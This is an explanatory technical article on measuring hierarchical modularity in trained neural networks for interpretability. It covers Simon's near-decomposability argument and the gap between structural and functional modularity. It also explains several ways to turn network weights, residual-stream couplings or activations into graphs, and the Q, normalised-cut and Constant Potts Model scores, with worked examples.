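# Measuring hierarchical modularity in trained neural networks for interpretability

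## What hierarchical modularity is and why interpreters look for it

A network is hierarchically modular if its parts form groups whose members interact mostly with each other, and if those groups divide into smaller groups of the same kind. Scientists have long looked for this pattern in brains, cells and human organisations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs, now look for it in those networks because they could study a network with this structure one piece at a time.

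### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs on its training examples. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

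Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains neurons of the kind just described, in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Anyone with a copy can read every weight, but doing so explains very little. Neuroscientists had the same problem with the far smaller nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. As He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out, a complete map of its neurons and connections was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

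Interpreters work with features because single neurons are often the wrong unit to study. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for some property of the input, such as an edge in an image or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes superposition as the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have neurons, so that features overlap on the same neurons. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated contexts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that methods applied directly to raw activations can mislead for this reason. The hypothesis is widely used, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether superposition, together with the idea that features are directions, is the right frame.

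A circuit is the subset of a network's components that suffices for a given behaviour. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a simple circuit in which two attention heads together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" appears again, the two heads make "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero, and seeing what changes. The part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they keep the part and switch off its neighbours. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such interventions as the test of an explanation and pictures of attention patterns only as clues.

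### Modules, and modules inside modules

Network science describes a system as a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. In a graph of a neural network, the nodes might be neurons, attention heads or features, and each edge has a weight that measures the strength of the connection. A module, also called a community, is a group of nodes more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the graph. A partition assigns every node to exactly one module. This is a problem when a network has superposition, because a neuron that helps represent several features may belong in several modules.

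A network with only one level of modules is modular but not hierarchical. Kaiser's (2011) guide to the study of brain wiring, *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis*, illustrates the difference with artificial networks of 24 nodes and 142 edges. One has two modules with no sub-modules. Another is hierarchical because its two modules each consist of two sub-modules. A hierarchy without modules seems impossible to Kaiser.

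People also call deep networks "hierarchical" in a different sense, meaning that their layers build on one another. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) observes that a layer lacks the dense internal connections that network science requires of a module, because neurons in the same layer of a simple network have no direct connections to each other. Modules in a graph of the weights therefore have to span multiple layers.

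Modules also differ from circuits in that researchers define a module by its connections alone, whereas they identify a circuit by a behaviour they have already chosen to study. A circuit may therefore span several modules, and one module may be involved in many circuits.

### Simon's argument for studying a system part by part

The case for studying modules predates modern neural networks. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that complex systems are very often hierarchical, meaning that they consist of subsystems that contain subsystems of their own, down to some lowest level. He defined subsystems by how intensely their parts interact, not by a chain of command, so one could find the groups in a society by recording who talks to whom.

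His main example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then a few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

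Simon wrote the heat flow as a matrix. The entry *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which heat passes from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. He called a system with such a matrix nearly decomposable. An algorithm that looks for modules in a graph in effect searches for an ordering of the nodes that produces blocks like these.

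Two properties follow:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Grouping the cubicles also leaves fewer interactions to study. In a building of 100 cubicles, there are 4,950 pairs that might affect each other. If they are grouped into ten rooms of ten, an observer needs only the 45 pairs inside each room and the 45 pairs of rooms, 495 in total. Further levels of grouping reduce the number more. An interpreter would like to do the same with a neural network by working out the inside of one module while treating the others as background, summarising each module by a few quantities, and then studying how the summaries interact.

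Simon argued that complex systems have this form because only systems with stable intermediate forms have had time to evolve. He illustrated this with a parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens. The second has to finish each watch in one go, because it falls apart if he is interrupted. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption as each part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

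It is doubtful how far this applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished parts into a larger whole. The parable therefore gives no strong reason to expect modules in a trained network, and researchers have to test for them.

The heat example is a limited guide to neural networks. A small flow of heat through a wall has little effect in the short run, but a neural network is nonlinear, and a few connections between modules may carry the signal that determines the output. Simon also cautioned that complex systems that are not hierarchic may largely escape our observation and understanding. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it appears hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not. A search for modules in a neural network runs the same risk, since it will find whatever is modular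 and overlook the rest.

### Structure and function can come apart

So far "modular" has meant structural modularity, a pattern of connections that researchers measure from the weights or another graph of the network. Functional modularity is the degree to which separate parts of the network do separate jobs, and showing it requires an intervention. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that the graph-theory sense of "modular" differs in important ways from what an engineer means by a modular system.

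*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) uses a small experiment to show how much the two can differ. The network has two modules of 25 neurons each. Within a module, every neuron connects to every other, but between the modules only a fraction *p* of the possible connections exist. Each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network must name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (odd or even). The modules could divide the work cleanly, with each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit for that digit's parity.

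The usual measure of structural modularity is the score *Q*, the share of edge weight inside modules minus the share expected by chance. In this network the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*), and with two equal modules the chance share is one half, which gives

*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*).

*Q* is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the last links between them disappear. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by testing how well each digit could be read out of each module, how much performance fell when they ablated a module, and how closely a module's activity followed one digit when the other varied. Even above *Q* = 0.4, a level most people would call very modular, the modules specialised only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only when *Q* was close to 0.5.

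This may be because about 11% of the possible connections remain at *Q* = 0.4, or some 70 in each direction, while the task needs only one bit. The spare capacity lets each module take part in the other's work. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons, and two of its three measures did not begin to rise until *Q* passed 0.49. These are toy networks with a structure imposed by hand, so the figures do not transfer to a language model, but one counterexample is enough to show that a high *Q* does not guarantee a division of labour.

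Conversely, jobs can separate even when neurons do not. The standard evidence for separate jobs is a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage, in which removing part A harms job 1 and spares job 2, while removing part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, they compared two tasks that have no computation in common. When they assigned neurons to tasks by how strongly each one responded and ablated the two sets, their index of double dissociation was 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08. They then replaced the sets of neurons with groups of directions in the activations, where each direction is a mixture of many neurons. The index rose to 0.37 with a rotation of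 the axes and to 0.47 with a more general linear change of axes.

A graph whose nodes are single neurons cannot represent modules of that kind. Saha and colleagues also distinguish functional modularity from superposition, though a network may have both. Superposition concerns whether features share the same limited set of dimensions, while functional modularity concerns whether one computation can fail and leave another intact.

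### Three questions, and a short history

Anyone who reports modules in a trained network has three questions to answer, and it makes sense to take them in order.

1. Is there more modular structure than chance gives? Some division always scores best, even in a random graph, and uneven weights alone can produce loose clusters.
2. Do the modules do distinct jobs? The connections cannot settle this, as the digit network shows, so it calls for ablation or some other intervention.
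3. Does the modularity score predict how easy the model is to interpret or edit? A network might have real modules with distinct jobs, each of them as opaque inside as the whole was before. To find out, one would have to compare networks with different scores and measure how well people or algorithms explain or change them.

The third question motivates the work, but for a long time it had the least evidence. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) wrote only that understanding and controlling this structure would "hopefully" make networks more interpretable to engineers.

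The methods came largely from brain research. Meunier, Lambiotte and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks*, tied Simon's idea to modern graph measures and found modules within modules in brain scans of 18 volunteers. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, applied community detection to small trained networks, grouping units with similar connections to the neighbouring layers. In 2020, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* turned the weights of small image classifiers into graphs, and a year later Filan and colleagues extended the approach to large ones. Later work on language models moved away from raw weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features that become active together,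 and *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* applied methods from brain research to features of Google's Gemma 3. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, returned to single neurons and reported thousands of communities in Llama-3.1-8B, including six neurons that promote a word beginning with a vowel after "an".

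## Turning a trained network into a graph

Before looking for modules, researchers have to decide what the nodes of the graph are and what determines an edge's strength. Different choices can produce very different graphs from the same network.

### What counts as a node

In a multilayer perceptron, the obvious node is the neuron. Filan and colleagues made every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, except for neurons that had lost all their connections to pruning. Pruning deletes weights from a network, usually the smallest ones.

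A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations computed with the same weights at every position, so one node can represent the whole channel. Filan and colleagues included only the convolutional layers in their graphs of these networks, omitting the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

In a transformer, each node can be an attention head. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 nodes. That gives about half a million pairs to compare, while using the model's MLP neurons as nodes would give about 105 billion. The drawback is that the graph omits the MLPs.

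Learned features are a fourth option. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Features suit a network with superposition better than neurons do, but someone has to train the dictionary first, and it reproduces the activations only approximately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses the model's own heads and neurons partly to avoid this approximation error.

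### Edges from the weights

The simplest recipe joins two neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them:

*A<sub>ij</sub>* = *A<sub>ji</sub>* = |*w<sub>ij</sub>*|.

All other entries of the adjacency matrix *A* are zero. The method uses only the weights, without any data or the biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums).

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

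- *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(3*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>)
- *y*<sub>1</sub> = 2*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> = *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2*h*<sub>2</sub>

Its adjacency matrix is:

| | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub> | *y*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
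| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *h*<sub>1</sub> | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *y*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *y*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best division puts *x*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> in one module and the other three nodes in a second. Ten of the 14 units of edge weight then lie inside modules. Half of the weight would be expected to lie there by chance, so *Q* = 10/14 − 1/2 ≈ 0.21.

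The matrix is symmetric, so it does not record that signals flow from inputs to outputs. It also drops the weights' signs. If *h*<sub>1</sub> computed 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> instead of 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, the network would compute a different function, but the graph would be the same.

For convolutional networks, the weight between two channels is a small grid of numbers, called a slice of the filter. Filan and colleagues used its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the grid, and got essentially the same results with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Many of these networks also have batch normalisation between layers, which rescales each channel by dividing by its typical spread σ and multiplying by a learned factor γ. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the correction as

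*A<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*a,b*</sub> | *K<sub>ij</sub>*(*a*,*b*) · γ<sub>*j*</sub> / √(σ<sub>*j*</sub>² + ε) |,

where *K<sub>ij</sub>* is the slice from channel *i* to channel *j* and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, nine entries of 0.1 have an L1 norm of 0.9, but with σ = 3 and γ = 0.5 the edge weight falls to 0.15. The sum discards the arrangement of the numbers in the grid, so a slice that detects vertical edges can get the same edge weight as one that blurs the image.

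### The same function with a different graph

A more serious problem with weight graphs is that infinitely many sets of weights give a ReLU network the same behaviour. Multiplying *z* by a positive number multiplies ReLU(*z*) by the same number, so multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, the same is true for every hidden neuron and any positive factor.

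Applying this to *h*<sub>1</sub> in the small network gives *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(30*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub>), *y*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1*h*<sub>1</sub> + 2*h*<sub>2</sub>. The outputs are the same as before for every input, but in the graph *y*<sub>1</sub> now has a stronger link to *h*<sub>2</sub> (1) than to *h*<sub>1</sub> (0.2). This moves *y*<sub>1</sub> to the other module. The best division becomes {*x*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>} and {*x*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>}, and *Q* drops to 0.13.

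The usual remedy is to choose one member of the family by a fixed rule. Filan and colleagues computed the length *s* of each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector, including the bias. They multiplied the incoming weights and bias by √2/*s* and the outgoing weights by *s*/√2, so that every incoming vector had length √2. Both versions of *h*<sub>1</sub> then have incoming weights of size 1.34 and 0.45 and outgoing weights of 4.47 and 2.24. After rescaling *h*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, the two networks have the same graph, and *y*<sub>1</sub> is grouped with *h*<sub>1</sub> again. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) shows that any ReLU network has a normalised version that computes the same function.

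Normalisation makes the graph consistent, but the score still depends on the rule used. Here it changes *Q* from 0.21 to 0.18, and a rule that fixed the lengths of the outgoing vectors could give another value. Scores are therefore comparable only between networks normalised by the same rule. Filan and colleagues applied their normalisation rule while training networks to be more modular, because training could otherwise improve the score by rescaling alone. For ordinary trained networks, they used their basic graph definition, which takes the weights as they are.

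The batch-normalisation correction solves half of the problem. If someone multiplies a channel's incoming weights by 10, the channel's spread σ also grows tenfold and the two changes cancel. But they can still raise γ and the channel's added constant while lowering the next layer's weights to compensate.

Changes other than rescaling can also leave a network's behaviour intact. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) list some, such as those that arise when some activations in a layer are linear combinations of the rest. They propose describing networks in a form that such changes do not affect, and expect this form to have sparser interactions.

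### Links through the residual stream

A graph that connects only adjacent layers leaves out most of the possible connections in a transformer. Each head and neuron reads from the residual stream, a shared vector that runs through all the layers, and adds its output back to it. A neuron in layer 2 can therefore directly affect one in layer 20.

Wang's recipe scores these links from the weights alone. If the matrix *W* describes what an earlier component writes to the stream and *R* describes what a later one reads, the edge weight is

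*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* runs from 0 to 1. For two neurons it is simply the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from. A neuron that writes along (1, 0) has *C* = 0.6 with a neuron that reads along (0.6, 0.8), and the value is still 0.6 if the first writes along (10, 0). Dividing by the two sizes thus removes the rescaling problem for these edges.

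Each pair of attention heads has three scores, because the earlier head can influence the later head's queries, keys or values. A head compares queries with keys to decide which tokens to attend to, then passes on values from those tokens. Li and colleagues used nearly the same products without dividing by the sizes, and summed the three into one edge.

Wang found 140,927 aligned neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, counting those with a cosine of 0.2 or more, whereas random directions in the model's 768-dimensional residual stream would produce about 14. Wang also selected unusually strong edges between attention heads. Their median length was five layers, so a graph that connects only adjacent layers would miss at least half of them.

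These edges keep their direction, from earlier to later components. They show only which connections the weights make possible, because a head's attention depends on the input and a strong link may carry no signal on a given text.

### Edges from activity

To find out which components are active together, researchers have to run the network on data. Hod and colleagues recorded activations on a validation set and joined each pair of neurons by

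*A<sub>ij</sub>* = ρ(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*)²,

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, meaning the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the activations. It is 1 whenever one activation always rises with the other, even along a curve. They took the activations before the ReLU, because afterwards all negative values are zero and the differences between them are lost. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 does not change their ranks, so rescaling has no effect on this graph.

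Correlation can link any two neurons, in the same layer or in distant ones. But it doesn't show the direction of influence, and two neurons may correlate only because both respond to the same input. This second problem is severe for attention heads. Li and colleagues measured each head's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and they warn that shared input inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. To correct for this, they remove the part of each head's activity that can be predicted from the overall length of the residual stream, then correlate what is left. This removes one shared influence, but others may remain.

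Methods differ in how they handle negative correlations. Squaring gives correlations of −0.6 and +0.6 the same edge weight, 0.36, so two neurons that are never active together can be grouped into the same module. Li and colleagues set negative values to zero, which treats negatively correlated heads as unrelated. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) keeps the signs and uses a community-detection method that accepts negative weights.

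Activity alone also does not reveal whether a neuron affected the output. Shilov and colleagues therefore built edges from attribution, an estimate of how much a component contributed to a particular output. For neuron *j* on prompt *x*, their score is

*a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = | *h<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) · ∂ log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) / ∂*h<sub>j</sub>* |,

where *h<sub>j</sub>* is the neuron's activation and *ŷ* is the token the model considers most likely to come next. The derivative gives the change in that token's log-probability per unit of activation, so the product approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. If a neuron's activation is ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the derivative is ten times smaller too, and the score does not change.

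They selected the five top-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt and counted how often each pair appeared together. Neurons that are selected often will appear together often by chance, so the edge weight is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a pair's count exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict.

In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose there are 10 million prompts and two neurons are each selected on 1% of them. If the neurons were independent, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32, so 1,200 coincidences give a z-score of only about 6. Two independent neurons selected on 1,000 prompts each would coincide 0.1 times on average, so five coincidences give a z-score of about 15. Shilov and colleagues required a z-score of at least 8 and at least five coincidences, because for such rare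 neurons even three coincidences would meet the z-score threshold.

The graph includes only MLP neurons at the last token of each prompt, so it omits attention heads and any computation at earlier tokens. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish a neuron that promotes a token from one that suppresses it. Co-occurrence graphs for learned features are built in a similar way.

### Why a layered graph is unlike a social network

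Researchers developed community detection on networks such as friendships, where any two nodes can be linked and two friends of the same person often know each other, forming a triangle. A graph of adjacent-layer weights contains no triangles, because neurons in the same layer have no direct connections.

This affects the chance level in *Q*. In the standard formula, the expected edge weight between nodes *i* and *j* is *k<sub>i</sub>k<sub>j</sub>*/2*m*, where *k* is a node's total edge weight and *m* is the total for the graph. In the small network, before rescaling, that gives 7 × 7/28 = 1.75 between *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, although no edge can exist there. Between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> it gives 4 × 7/28 = 1. If the chance model allowed only links between adjacent layers and kept each node's total weight to the layer before and the layer after, the expected weight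 between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> would be 4 × 4/8 = 2.

*Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) introduced a chance model for graphs that have two kinds of node and links only between nodes of different kinds. A deeper network needs a separate expectation for each pair of adjacent layers. In the small network, the correction leaves *Q* at 0.21 because the modules are perfectly balanced, but it can change *Q* when modules are spread unevenly across layers.

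Another way around the problem is to measure the similarity between neurons in the same layer. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) groups neurons in a layer that draw on similar inputs. One could instead group them by their effects on later layers, but *Clustering units in neural networks* reports that these two kinds of similarity produce consistently different modules.

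### Removing weak edges

Correlation gives nearly every pair of nodes an edge, so researchers often delete the weak edges, a step called thresholding. Unlike pruning, which changes the network itself and often involves further training to recover accuracy, thresholding changes only the graph. The graph may therefore omit connections that the network still uses. For example, 4,000 weights of 0.01 can each look negligible but together contribute as much as one weight of 40.

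There are several ways to choose which edges stay:

- A fixed cutoff is simple, but it can leave nodes with no edges at all.
- Keeping each node's strongest edges avoids this, though it also links nodes that have no close partners. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* keeps the top 20 for each of 4,096 units.
- A statistical test keeps edges that are unusual for their kind. Wang found that 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 were coupled significantly more strongly than random directions, too many to be a useful selection. Comparing each edge with others of the same type and layer distance left 1,051 of 28,512.

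Thresholding changes the modules more in some graphs than in others. In *Weight Thresholding on Complex Networks*, Yan, Jeub and colleagues (2018) thresholded artificial networks and real ones, including brain wiring and airline routes. Communities in the real networks survived the loss of most edges because heavy edges tended to join nodes with many connections. When the researchers destroyed that pattern, the communities were no longer robust. The pattern cannot exist in an unpruned, fully connected layer, where all neurons have the same number of connections, so we have little reason to expect the same robustness there.

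The modules can also change abruptly as the threshold changes. *Resilience of human brain functional coactivation networks under thresholding* (2014) describes a brain network that kept the same four main modules over a range of thresholds, then suddenly broke into more than 300. *Graph analysis and modularity of brain functional connectivity networks* (Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone, 2017) proposes choosing the threshold by percolation analysis, which tracks how the graph's largest connected piece breaks up as edges are removed. A simpler precaution is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds and report whether the modules stay the same.

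Weak edges have little effect on the weighted modularity score, even when the graph keeps every edge. *Resolving Structure in Human Brain Organization* (2013) reports that randomly rewiring a large share of the weakest edges barely changed the score, while rewiring even a few of the strongest lowered it drastically.

The table summarises the main recipes.

| Recipe for an edge | Data needed | Blind spots |
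|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight between adjacent layers | None | Sign, direction, biases, attention, links that skip layers; changes under rescaling |
| L1 norm of a convolution slice, with batch-normalisation correction | None beyond the stored σ and γ | Sign, direction, spatial pattern of the filter, links that skip layers; rescaling only partly corrected |
| Coupling through the residual stream | None | Sign; whether a link carries anything on a given input, including where heads attend |
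| Squared Spearman correlation | Activations on a sample of inputs | Sign, direction, cause; shared input can create edges |
| Co-attribution z-score | Activations and gradients on many prompts | Sign, direction; as used so far, attention heads and all tokens but the last |

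## Scoring a division into modules

Six nodes can be divided into modules in 203 ways, and 20 nodes in more than 50 trillion. Researchers therefore need a score that ranks the divisions, and an algorithm that finds a good one without trying them all. Studies of neural networks have used three scores: the modularity score *Q*, the normalised cut and the Constant Potts Model. A graph of two triangles joined by one edge is small enough that all three scores can be calculated by hand.

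### The modularity score *Q*

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced *Q*. They subtracted the share expected by chance because the share of edge weight inside modules, taken alone, reaches its maximum of 1 when every node is in the same module. The formula is

*Q* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> [ *w<sub>c</sub>*/*m* − (*K<sub>c</sub>*/2*m*)² ].

Here *w<sub>c</sub>* is the total edge weight inside module *c*, *m* is the total edge weight of the graph, and *K<sub>c</sub>* is the module's total degree, the sum of the edge weights at each of its nodes. An edge inside the module counts twice in *K<sub>c</sub>*, once for each end, and an edge leaving the module counts once. The squared term is the chance level. If someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random, *K<sub>c</sub>* of the 2*m* halves would belong to module *c*, so an edge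 would have both ends in the module with probability (*K<sub>c</sub>*/2*m*)².

The two triangles have seven edges in all. Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so

*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.357.

Putting all six nodes in one module gives 0, and putting each node in its own module gives −0.17.

Newman and Girvan found that networks with clear communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. But the highest possible score depends on the size of the graph. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) calculated in *Resolution limit in community detection* that it is about 1 − 2/√*m* for a connected graph with *m* edges, which gives 0.80 for 100 edges and 0.98 for 10,000. Scores from graphs of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Even random graphs can score highly.

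### The normalised cut

The normalised cut adds up, over all modules, the fraction of each module's total degree that belongs to edges leaving it:

n-cut = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> cut<sub>*c*</sub>/*K<sub>c</sub>*,

where cut<sub>*c*</sub> is the edge weight between module *c* and the rest of the graph. Low values are good. Each triangle has one leaving edge and a total degree of 7, which gives 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 ≈ 0.286. The division by *K<sub>c</sub>* matters because minimising the cut weight alone often just separates a single node from everything else, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*.

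To read a published value, one needs to know what a graph without structure would score. Suppose that edges form without regard to the modules, and that module *c* has a share *s<sub>c</sub>* of the graph's total degree. An edge that starts in *c* then ends outside it with probability 1 − *s<sub>c</sub>*. Since the shares add up to 1, the sum over *k* modules is

n-cut ≈ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (1 − *s<sub>c</sub>*) = *k* − 1,

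whatever the sizes of the modules.

Filan and colleagues used 12 modules, so their reference value is 11. Their small convolutional networks scored between 10.90 and 10.95 before training, and their multilayer perceptrons between 10.2 and 10.4. VGG-16, a large image classifier, scored 7.80 after training. If one picks a module at random, then picks one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leads outside the module is n-cut/*k*. For VGG-16 this is 0.65, so its modules are far from separate.

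The number of modules has a large effect on the score. These are Filan and colleagues' averages for pruned multilayer perceptrons trained on handwritten digits:

| Modules (*k*) | No structure (*k* − 1) | Trained networks | n-cut/*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 6 | 4.56 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.14 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 11 | 8.88 | 0.74 |

The seemingly impressive result for two modules probably reflects the networks' layers rather than anything they learned. The networks had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. If the weights had the same average size everywhere, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would score 0.34. Shuffling the weights within each layer would not change the score of such a cut, and the shuffled networks scored 0.33. A layered network has some structure before any training, so *k* − 1 is only a rough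 guide for it.

When all modules have the same total degree, the normalised cut and *Q* carry the same information. The share of edge weight inside modules is then 1 − n-cut/*k* and the chance level is 1/*k*, so

*Q* = (*k* − 1 − n-cut)/*k*.

For the triangles, this gives *Q* = (1 − 0.286)/2 = 0.357, as before. If VGG-16's modules were balanced, its n-cut of 7.80 would correspond to a *Q* of about 0.27, slightly below the range Newman and Girvan reported as typical.

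### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, replaced the comparison with a random graph by a comparison with a fixed density. In the form now common, their Constant Potts Model gives a partition the score

*H* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> [ *w<sub>c</sub>* − γ *n<sub>c</sub>*(*n<sub>c</sub>* − 1)/2 ],

where *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of nodes in module *c* and γ is the resolution parameter. Every unit of edge weight inside a module adds 1, and every pair of nodes inside it costs γ, whether or not they share an edge. A module of two or more nodes therefore adds to the score only if its average edge weight per pair is above γ.

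With the triangles as separate modules, *H* = 6 − 6γ. With all six nodes in one module, there are seven edges and 15 pairs, so *H* = 7 − 15γ. Separating the triangles is better when γ is above 1/9, the density of edges between them (one out of nine possible). Above γ = 1, leaving every node on its own is better still.

In a weighted graph, γ has the same units as the edge weights. Shilov and colleagues used z-scores as edge weights and six values of γ from 32 to 1,024. At the lowest value, a module adds to the score only if its average z-score over all pairs of nodes is above 32, counting missing edges as zero.

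*Q* can also have a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies its chance term. Modules are smaller when γ is above 1 and larger when it is below 1.

### Searching with eigenvectors

Finding the partition with the highest *Q* or the lowest normalised cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large graph. Practical methods search for a good partition and may miss the best one.

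Spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used, searches for a low normalised cut with a chosen number of modules *k*:

1. Compute the normalised Laplacian, *L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*A*, where *A* is the adjacency matrix, *I* is the identity matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' total edge weights.
2. Find the *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, so each node now has *k* coordinates.
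3. Group the nodes by these coordinates with *k*-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning points to the nearest of *k* centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.

This works because an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue has similar values at strongly connected nodes. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it carries no information. The second, suitably scaled, has the values 1, 1 and 0.59 on one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 on the other, with the values closer to zero at the ends of the connecting edge. Splitting the nodes by sign recovers the triangles.

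An exact solution would have to give every node in a module the same number. Dropping that requirement turns a hard search into standard linear algebra, but makes the answer approximate. The second eigenvalue is a lower bound on the normalised cut of any division in two. Here it is 0.205, and the true minimum is 0.286. Von Luxburg stresses that there is no general guarantee of the result's quality. On some ladder-shaped graphs, a closely related method cuts lengthwise through many rungs even though a crosswise cut would sever only two edges.

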